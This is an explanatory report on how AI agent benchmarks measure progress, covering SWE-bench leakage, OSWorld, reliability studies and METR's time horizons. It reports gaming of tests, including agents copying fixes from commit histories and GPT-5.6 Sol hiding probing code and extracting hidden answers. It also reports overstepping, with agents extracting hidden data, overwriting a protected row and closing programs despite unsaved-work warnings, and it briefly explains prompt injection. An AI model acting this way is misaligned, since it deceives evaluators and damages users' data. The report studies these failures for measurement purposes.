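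The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%. At 80.9%, the benchmark was close to saturation, the point at which the best systems score too high to be distinguished.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The benchmark's public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after AI agents supervised by a researcher had judged 200 of the tasks (27.4%) broken and a group of engineers had judged 249 (34.1%) broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which describes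 an independent audit of the whole set, reported that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. By the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little, but the same count includes only about 30 of these. So in at least 26 cases, the model met a requirement that the instructions had left out or misstated. It may have guessed the requirement, remembered it or found it somewhere.

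Flaws in a benchmark can lower or raise agents' scores. Repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench (2026), another coding benchmark, raised most agents' scores, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 improved by 12.1%. In the other direction, *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on Verified in which an average of 7.8% of the fixes that passed were wrong, and a check of 251 fixes by an early GPT-4 agent, which found that the issue text contained the complete solution in about a third of cases.

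### Memorized solutions

Suppose a new model fixes the username bug and an older one didn't. The new model may be better at tracing bugs, or it may have seen Django's fix in training. Its developer may have trained it on thousands of problems in the same format, making it better at this kind of exercise than at other programming. Or it may have found the answer in the test environment. All four raise the score, but only the first is the general skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

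Memorization is the easiest of these to test for. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but none of the code, and asked which file contained the bug. On SWE-bench Verified, the models named a correct file between 60% and 76% of the time, with o3 scoring highest. On problems from seven other popular Python projects, o3 scored 55%. Some issues mention the file, but excluding them widened the gap, with o3 scoring 70% on Verified and 47% on the other projects.

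An experienced Django programmer could often name a file without looking, so a model's ability to do it doesn't prove that it memorized solutions. The other projects may also have less predictable file names. A second experiment avoids this difficulty by comparing old and new problems from the same 12 projects. The researchers deleted the functions that needed fixing, asked models to rewrite them, and counted how many five-token sequences in the answers also appeared in the real fix. For Claude Opus 4, the overlap was 34.9% on Verified and 18.2% on more recent problems, which is strong evidence that the model had memorized parts of the older solutions.

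OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models for memorized material over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the new search pattern when given little more than the username problem's catalog number. OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been nearly impossible. The tests for one of these required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of Django.

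### Disguised and recent problems

A model may remember something about a problem without needing that memory to solve it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by disguising the code, much as Kambhampati's group had disguised its block puzzles. Their software renamed files and functions consistently, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also reworded the issue, reordered the code and rewrote some passages without changing what they did.

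| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 problems with the clearest leaks) | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

The models lost between 8% and 25% of their original scores. The new names caused most of the drop, and rewording the issue made little difference. The agents also had to search much more. On one Django bug, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix. Part of the loss does not indicate cheating, because a human programmer who knows Django would also slow down if somebody renamed everything in it.

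A more direct way to rule out memory is to use problems that did not exist when the model was trained. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live keep adding recent GitHub issues for this purpose, and LiveCodeBench adds recent programming contest problems. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench problems that were newer than the model. It solved 17.3% of them both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise does not make unfamiliar problems harder. But the sample is small, and they tested only one model this way.

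That 17.3% is far below the same model's 46.8% on Verified. The recent problems may be harder, so a skeptic can't safely attribute the whole difference to leaked data. GPT-5.4-mini still solved 35.6% of the Verified problems when the familiar names were disguised, so losing those names accounts for only part of the difference. Neither result shows how a stronger model would do on recent problems.

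### Tuning to the test

A developer can overfit to a benchmark without training on its problems. The model then improves more on the test than on the work the test is meant to represent. The method for building SWE-bench is automatic, so anyone can use it to turn other GitHub projects into similar practice problems. Training on these problems does teach a model to fix bugs, but the important question is how much of that skill carries over to different work.

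Liang and colleagues repeated their file-naming test on 75 problems from C# projects, part of an internal benchmark. The projects were about as large as those in Verified and the issues about as long, but o3 named a correct file only 30% of the time, compared with 76% on Verified. This shows that knowledge of Verified's 12 Python projects doesn't transfer well. It is weaker evidence about fixing bugs, because an agent that can search the code doesn't need to guess the file.

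The best entry Wu and colleagues found on a set of 128 Java problems had solved 29% of them, while the best entries on Verified at the time had solved more than 70%. This comparison is also weak, because the Java problems were harder and the Java entries used older models.

Private problem sets offer better protection because developers can't train on the problems or adjust their agents to individual ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs FrontierCode 2.0, a set of 132 tasks that the AI company Cognition has kept unpublished. The benchmark grades agents on whether a maintainer would merge their changes, a stricter standard than passing tests.

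### Copied answers

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. A coding agent can do this if the commit history (the record of changes to the code) in its copy of the repository extends past the date of the bug. It can then look up the fix and copy it. Using recent problems doesn't prevent this, because the answer is in the test environment rather than in the model's memory. Finding the fix this way shows some initiative, but it doesn't work on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

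Testers can detect copying by reading the log of the agent's commands. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from commit histories. It is less clear how common this was. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, says over half of the apparent successes on SWE-bench Pro may be retrieved answers, but the blog is repeating someone else's finding and the vendor has products to sell. If the figure is even roughly right, the rise to 80.3% is weak evidence of skill. SWE-bench Pro is therefore poor evidence for either side until someone publishes a careful count of the copied solutions.

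### How much of the gain leaked data can explain

Wu and colleagues made the most useful estimate of leakage in Verified. They counted a fix as leaked if the model had trained on the project's code and the fix was still in that code at the model's training cutoff. To check the first condition, they asked models to complete unusual, hard-to-guess lines from each project. All the closed models they examined appeared to have trained on every project. To check the second, they searched the last version of each project before the cutoff for each fix. This left 174 of the 500 problems that were probably clean for most of the leading entries.

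On the clean problems, the ten best entries as of October 2025 scored 5.2–11.8% lower in relative terms. The top entry's score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%. Scores fell more, by 20–29%, on problems that take a person one to four hours, but only 25 of these were clean. The top entry solved nine of them, and solving two more would have nearly closed the gap.

The same correction was larger for older models, at 42.5% in 2023 compared with 5.2% for the best entry of 2025. Scores on the clean problems therefore grew proportionally faster than scores on the full set, by a factor of about 1.6. If leaked solutions had been the main cause of the rise, scores on the clean problems should have fallen further behind. Liang and colleagues found that newer Claude models reproduce more of the original fixes word for word. Both results can be true if newer models have memorized more fixes but depend less on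 them.

Wu and colleagues' method probably misses some leaks. In many of the problems it counts as clean, a later programmer rewrote or removed the fix, but a model may still have seen that fix in an older copy of the code or in the pull request itself. As a rough check, the 31 nearly impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved make up about six percentage points of its score, and disguising the code reduced models' scores by 8% to 25%. Leaked data and familiarity might therefore account for between a twentieth and a quarter of recent scores on Verified. That is enough to make small differences between models meaningless, but not to explain most of the rise from 2%.

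### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench gives agents a command line and a wider range of tasks, including system administration, training models and scientific computing. Its developers replace it as agents catch up. In May 2025, Merrill and Shaw (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 had the best score on the first version, at 43.2%. By October 2026, two models had scored above 87% on version 2.1 in runs by Vals AI (*Terminal-Bench 2.1*, 2026), which has since retired the test.

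Version 3.0 was much harder. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 85.8% on version 2.1, led at the release of Terminal-Bench 3.0 with 34.4%. Version 4.0 followed with 66 tasks. The Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, two of them because solutions had become public, fixed 19 others and gave agents eight hours per task. Artificial Analysis and Snorkel AI, a data company, list these scores on version 4.0:

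| Model | Score | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67.2% | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 65.2% | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 64.1% | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.8% | Snorkel AI |

The scores in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* come from the company's own runs and date from late November 2026. Snorkel AI gives a margin of about three points either way for its two scores. On a set of only 66 tasks, Kimi and GPT-6.2 Astra differ by two, so their order means little.

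The score rose from 34% to 67% in only months. The repairs and the longer time limit probably account for some of the gain, although the team also made the benchmark harder by removing two tasks that every current model could solve. Leaked solutions are a less likely explanation than on SWE-bench because the tasks are much newer, but they are public, so leaks will become more likely as developers train new models.

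## Computer-use and browser agents

Coding agents work mostly with text, but much office work involves using menus, forms and web pages. Computer-use agents do this work by viewing the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard, so their progress helps show whether the gains in coding carry over to other work.

### One step of a computer-use agent

Suppose an agent has to book a hotel room, and a pop-up advertisement covers the page. The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the task and a record of earlier steps. The model finds the button that closes the advertisement and replies with an action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. According to Google's developer guide *Computer use*, the developer's own software has to carry out the action. The software then takes a new screenshot, and the next step begins.

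A misplaced click often produces no error message, whereas a failed program usually prints one. The page may look the same, or a different page may open, and the model has to detect the mistake from the next screenshot. The screen can also change between the screenshot and the click. In one test, a pop-up drifted across the page, so agents that had correctly located its button clicked where the button used to be.

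Results are also harder to check than in programming. A software project often has tests already, while a desktop task needs its own script that inspects the computer's final state and accepts every valid result. If the task is to find the shortest walking route and the script checks only the places along the way, it will also accept a driving route. Training by reinforcement learning needs many such scripts and a fresh virtual computer for each attempt. Agents also can't practice freely on a real bank's website. If progress is as narrow as some skeptics say, it should therefore be slower in computer use than in programming.

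### OSWorld

The best-known test of these agents is *OSWorld* (2024), a set of 369 tasks on a Linux computer with ordinary programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. A typical task is to fill a picture's background with green. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* website, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model at launch completed 12.24%.

XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong corrected many of the tasks in July 2025. The later scores below come from a copy of the official results, the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) by Yutori, a company that makes web agents.

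| Date | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model at launch | 12.2% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3 (specialized for computer use) | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

More than one company made these gains. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives mid-2026 scores of 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 78.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

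Scaffolds greatly raised the scores of some older models. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% by itself and 51.0% when a small second model helped it locate things on the screen, so many of its failures came from misjudging where things were rather than from poor planning. By 2026 general models scored far higher without such help. Scaffolds still improved results, and Sonnet 4.6 went from 72.1% to 81.5% in one that also let it run code. The highest score Yutori lists, 90.2%, belongs to a system of this kind.

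### What an OSWorld score means

Epoch AI examined every task when the best score was still almost 70%. Most were simple, with a median of six actions such as clicks or text entries. About 15% needed only a terminal, where the agent types commands. In another 30%, the agent could replace much of the clicking with short programs, such as a few lines of Python to fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet. A rising score may therefore partly reflect better coding.

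Those two groups can't be the whole explanation, however. Even if Fable 5 solved every task in them, it must also have solved about three quarters of the remaining tasks to score 86%. The best model at OSWorld's launch solved an eighth of the whole set.

Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. One grading script required a noon pickup for a rental car, though the instructions gave no time of day. Another accepted any reduction in a spreadsheet's zoom level, even to an unreadable 10%. With errors this common, a score around 90% is close to saturation. Another tenth of the tasks depended on live websites and could become easier or harder at any time.

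The comparison with people is also rough. The 72% comes from college students who did the tasks before the corrections, and some of them probably had to learn unfamiliar programs as they went. An agent that scores above 72% may therefore not outperform a skilled office worker.

Scripts that check only the final state can also miss mistakes along the way. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and used language models to grade each one, checking their grading against human judgments. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current subgoal were still among the tested models' main problems.

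### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its collaborators built a harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for those in the original. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's rules, matching receipts in an email account with bank charges, and finding an employee number in an old report. A new email changes the task halfway through, and the agent has to ask the user about a discrepancy before submitting the claim.

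Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent fully completes a task only if it passes all of them, while the partial score also gives credit for passing some. At the release in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6% of tasks with a partial score of 54.8%, at about $72 per task. The same model scored over 83% on the original OSWorld.

Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a results page by a partner in the benchmark, had these scores in late November 2026:

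| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39.25% | 69.56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.34% | 62.72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |

The page also lists another run of Opus 5 with the same settings and a full-completion rate of only 31.43%, with no explanation for the difference. An August revision to the benchmark's tasks and grading may be the cause. The best full-completion rate therefore rose from about 21% to between 31% and 44% in five months.

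These results don't fit a simple model of compounding errors. If Opus 5 had an independent 78% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would fully complete about one task in a thousand. Its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. Task length partly explains this. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed any that take longer than 163 minutes. But agents also did badly on many short tasks. On 44% of those that a skilled person finishes within half an hour, the models' average partial score was below 30%.

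OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score, so it is not directly comparable with Opus 4.8's 20.6%. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, OpenAI also used only the tasks that run offline, simulated the delays of real use, and reported the best result at any reasoning setting. OpenAI gave Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 65.7% on the offline tasks, also with simulated delays, so Astra gained about seven points. Astra took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75, which may matter more to a user.

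Steel.dev gives no full-completion rate for Astra, and the partial score doesn't reliably predict it. An agent from the company Simular had a partial score of 73.0% but fully completed only 28.25% of the tasks, while Muse Spark 1.3 fully completed more tasks despite a lower partial score. Anthropic reported a full-completion rate of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but it had modified the tasks and grading. Because the best scores of late 2026 come from several different versions of the test, small differences between them are not very informative.

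### Tests on live websites

WebArena, a benchmark on which GPT-4 completed about 14% of the tasks in 2023, uses copies of websites. Real sites change, show pop-ups and sometimes block automated visitors. For *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 300 tasks across 136 live sites and had people judge the results. The agents scored far lower than they had in published results on WebVoyager, an earlier web benchmark. Apart from Anthropic's and OpenAI's computer-use agents, many recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

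The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* has results for 12 models on the same tasks, using two scaffolds, SeeAct and the newer Browser-Use. GPT-5 in SeeAct had the highest score, 42.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7% in SeeAct and 40.0% in Browser-Use, which cost more than six times as much to run. But VentureBeat reports that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 61.0% on this benchmark, citing figures that Google published to promote its own agent, which scored 65.7%.

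Differences in the scaffold, the graders or the state of the websites could explain a gap of more than 20 points for one model without any cheating. But the gap is larger than most differences between models, so a company's score on live sites is weak evidence of progress unless someone else repeats the test. All these results date from 2025 and don't show how well the much stronger models of 2026 perform.

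### Success on every attempt

Most benchmarks report how often an agent succeeds on a single attempt. A shop that lets an agent issue refunds needs it to succeed every time. If p is the chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding on all of k attempts is p<sup>k</sup>. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time therefore gets through eight attempts in a row with probability 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43%. For a 90% chance of eight successes, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time on each. (Time horizons show a similar effect, as they are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%.)

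Repeated attempts at a task are not always independent. An agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth also averages 90%, but it solves those nine on all eight attempts. Its users can learn which task to do themselves.

The right measure of an agent's success depends on the concern. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt succeeds eight times in a row only 0.4% of the time, so it is far too unreliable for unsupervised work. But it succeeds at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time, so it is still dangerous if the task is to break into a computer system and failed attempts have no consequences.

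Yao and colleagues introduced the stricter measure in 2024 with tau-bench, a test in which the agent plays a customer service representative. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the company's rules, and looks up or changes records such as flight bookings. Other researchers later found errors in 24 of the test's 50 airline tasks.

### The agent reliability study

The group around Narayanan and Kapoor has made the fullest attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA's assistant questions and the 26 sound airline tasks from tau-bench, and ran each task five times. Their 12 measures fall into four groups:

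- Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions and cost about the same.
- Robustness is how much accuracy survives when the researchers rephrase the instructions, change data formats or make tools fail.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how seldom the agent breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks one.

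The overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose much more. The score improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and were better calibrated, meaning that when they claimed 80% confidence, they were right closer to 80% of the time. Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats. But repeated runs of the same task still often ended differently, and larger models were frequently less consistent than small ones. On GAIA, the models' confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones than before, and for some of the latest models it was worse.

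The way Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency affects how one should read this. For each task they compute

(2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>

where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average over tasks. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If a new model solves 80% of the time what an old model never solved, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36. Yet its chance of five successes in a row, if runs are independent, rises from zero to 33%, and any user would prefer it.

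The study deliberately separates reliability from accuracy, so flat consistency is compatible with agents that fail much less often than they used to. The study is good evidence for the skeptics' reply about brittleness insofar as users still can't tell which run will go wrong, but it gives little reason to think that agents have become no more dependable at working on their own. It also covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each.

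### Changed layouts and hostile text

The format changes in the study included renamed fields and dates written differently. A person would barely notice them, and most models handled them well. Changes to a screen pose a different problem, because the agent has to find the right button again from the image. The drifting pop-up is an extreme example, and the poor results on live sites may partly reflect ordinary redesigns, but neither measures how much a changed layout alone reduces an agent's performance.

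Prompt injection is a more serious form of brittleness. A web page or email can contain text written to look like an instruction to the agent, and the agent may follow it instead of the user's instructions. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive the user's request and the page's content as parts of the same input and have to determine which parts carry authority. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* lists prompt injections and online scams among the risks of such agents, and says the company trained the model to resist them and gave developers controls over risky actions.

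Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study, as most benchmarks do. An ordinary success rate is a poor measure of how well an agent resists attack, since an attacker looks for the cases where the agent fails and can try many times. An agent that resists 99% of attempts may be safe from accidents but not from a determined person. This weakness limits the danger from agents by making companies slower to trust them with important accounts, but it also adds to the danger by letting strangers misuse the agents that companies do trust.

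### Which failures shrink and which persist

Agents have improved most clearly at locating where to click. In mid-2025 o3 could hardly use a desktop without another model to locate items on the screen, and a year later general models did most short tasks from screenshots alone. Newer models may also be getting stuck less. On OSWorld, raising the step limit from 50 to 100 did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Sonnet 4, but it raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 58.1% to 62.9%. These were single runs, so chance could account for some of the difference.

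The remaining failures in *OSWorld 2.0* had more to do with keeping track of the task. Agents forgot stated requirements, overlooked messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. Less than 7% of their activity showed signs of recovering from mistakes or repairing them. In a task about purchase orders, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 left the row alone but missed a colleague's approval. This analysis covers models from before Opus 5, whose higher rate of full completion suggests that some of these failures have become rarer.

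Another persistent problem is what agents do when something blocks them. In about a third of the tasks, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 went around the visible interface, and in about 14% they extracted hidden data from an application. One agent repeatedly shut down an office program, ignoring its warnings about unsaved documents. Another noticed that the disk had 398 megabytes free but still filled it by downloading 372 megabytes of audio. A skeptic can fairly call these agents unreliable, but they failed by doing too much rather than giving up, unlike the 2023 agents that got stuck on a sign-up form.

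## The length of tasks that agents can complete

Most benchmarks give a percentage on their own set of tasks, and agents have outgrown many of these sets within a year or two. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on an old test and its harder replacement can't be joined into one long trend. METR solved this by measuring every task in the same unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. By this measure, agents' autonomy has grown very fast. Critics object to the unit, the way METR timed people, and the choice of tasks.

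### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, began with 170 tasks that a program can score. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person less than a minute. Another 97 come from HCAST, METR's collection of problems in programming, security and machine learning, and the last seven are research engineering problems that take about eight hours each. Examples of different lengths are:

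| Task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data to another format, inferring the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips | 8 hours |

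METR had people attempt most of the tasks. They knew the field but not the particular project, and their attempts, more than 800 in all, took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the average time of the successful attempts. METR then ran each model on the same tasks and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, and *h* and β are fitted separately to each model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is large, the model completes nearly all tasks shorter than its horizon and almost none that are longer.

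A five-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person five hours. The model usually takes much less time. In a January 2026 note listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa tried to clear up the common misunderstanding that such a model can work alone for five hours.

### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'.

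These two figures determine the curve. In the formula, the odds of success are exp(β(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)), and an 80% chance means odds of four to one. The 50% horizon of 289 minutes is 10.7 times as long as the 80% horizon of 27 minutes, or about 3.42 doublings, so β = ln 4 / 3.42, which is about 0.41. A 90% chance means odds of nine to one, which requires a task over 40 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or about seven minutes. A manager who wanted nine successes out of ten could therefore only give this model tasks far shorter than the headline figure of nearly five hours.

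Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler formula, the half-life model. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The chance of success is then

P(success) = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

and the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 this gives 93 minutes, over three times METR's figure. The two models also disagree about long tasks. For a 16-hour task, METR's curve gives Opus 4.5 a 33% chance of success, while the half-life model gives it 10%.

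In METR's results, Opus 4.5 therefore fails more short tasks and completes more long ones than a constant failure rate would imply. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. If some 20-minute tasks contain a step the model cannot do, it will fail them every time, but it may do well on a long task without such a step. Mixing easy and hard tasks makes the success rate fall more gradually as tasks get longer. This supports the skeptics' complaint about brittleness, because the length of a task is then a poor guide to whether the agent will finish it. But it counts against the prediction that small errors would keep agents from finishing long tasks.

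METR observed few failures on short tasks and few successes on long ones, so both ends of the curve depend heavily on its assumed shape. The seven-minute estimate illustrates the formula and is not a measurement.

### The trend since GPT-4

In January 2026 METR revised its task suite, which now had 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's later estimate for Opus 4.6, and METR's running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers Claude Mythos Preview.

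| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
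| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

The figures for models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 date from January. In March METR made a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which would put Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes or more. The change is small compared with the width of the intervals.

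Kwa and colleagues had found in 2025 that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 on, with a possible acceleration in 2024. The revised tasks made the acceleration look stronger:

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (with the old values for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
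| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of the change came from the tasks. The revision lowered the measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The exact doubling time therefore depends on which tasks METR includes, but every version of the suite shows faster growth since 2023 than over the whole period.

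The estimates in the last rows of the horizon table are the least certain. Measuring a horizon well requires a model to fail a good number of tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones METR had. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR regards any value above 16 hours on these tasks as unreliable, so the table gives only a lower limit for Mythos Preview.

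Even people who expected fast progress underestimated it. At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, a 12-hour horizon would reach 32 hours after ten months. At one doubling every four months, it would reach 68 hours. She also pointed out that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code), jobs that would take a person weeks or months, although the results had flaws.

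*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning became a sizable part of computing spending. The reasoning is that a company can multiply a small expense several times in a year but can't do the same with its whole budget.

### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had a further problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its simple ReAct scaffold (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

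A tester can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. For most earlier models the choice would not matter much, but Sol's horizon depended so heavily on it that METR did not regard the values as robust. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a strong model has few honest failures, so how the tester classifies a handful of long tasks determines where the curve crosses 50%.

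Counting cheating as failure is the cautious way to measure honest skill. But someone worried about dangerous agents can't dismiss these runs as measurement errors, because an agent that gets around a test's rules has found and carried out a plan that its testers did not foresee. METR adds that the rate of cheating can depend on the scaffold's instructions as well as the model's tendency to cheat.

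### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that are more open-ended than those in the original suite, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer.

The new estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. At the central estimate, task length grows about tenfold a year, and the ends of the interval imply about fivefold and fiftyfold. The rate is still poorly known, but the whole interval is below the original trend's seven months, with no sign of the slowdown that some people had expected for 2026.

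In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extended the older trend and projected that agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow from 16 hours to 167 in about a year. This assumes that the trend continues and that hours on the old and new tasks are comparable, neither of which is certain.

The update also includes tasks that call for judgment, on which results were weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of them. Models had to score philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people, and design new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers graded.

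Newsroom America writes that METR's staff considered none of these designs useful, but it also quotes more favorable ratings from METR, which calls the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and that of models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both may be true, since a design can just meet a minimum standard without being one that the staff would want to use. METR's ratings are the better guide to the direction of change, and they indicate clear progress within a year, from a low level, on a task that no program can score.

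The speed of that progress is still unknown. Two grades a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

### Are the human times good enough?

Every horizon depends on the times that METR recorded for people, which Nathan Witkin considers the weakest part of the method. In *Against the METR graph*, he writes that METR relied on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its own peers. His criticism has some merit. Only 286 of 558 human attempts at the HCAST tasks succeeded. In the January 2026 suite, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. These long tasks determine the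 horizons of the newest models.

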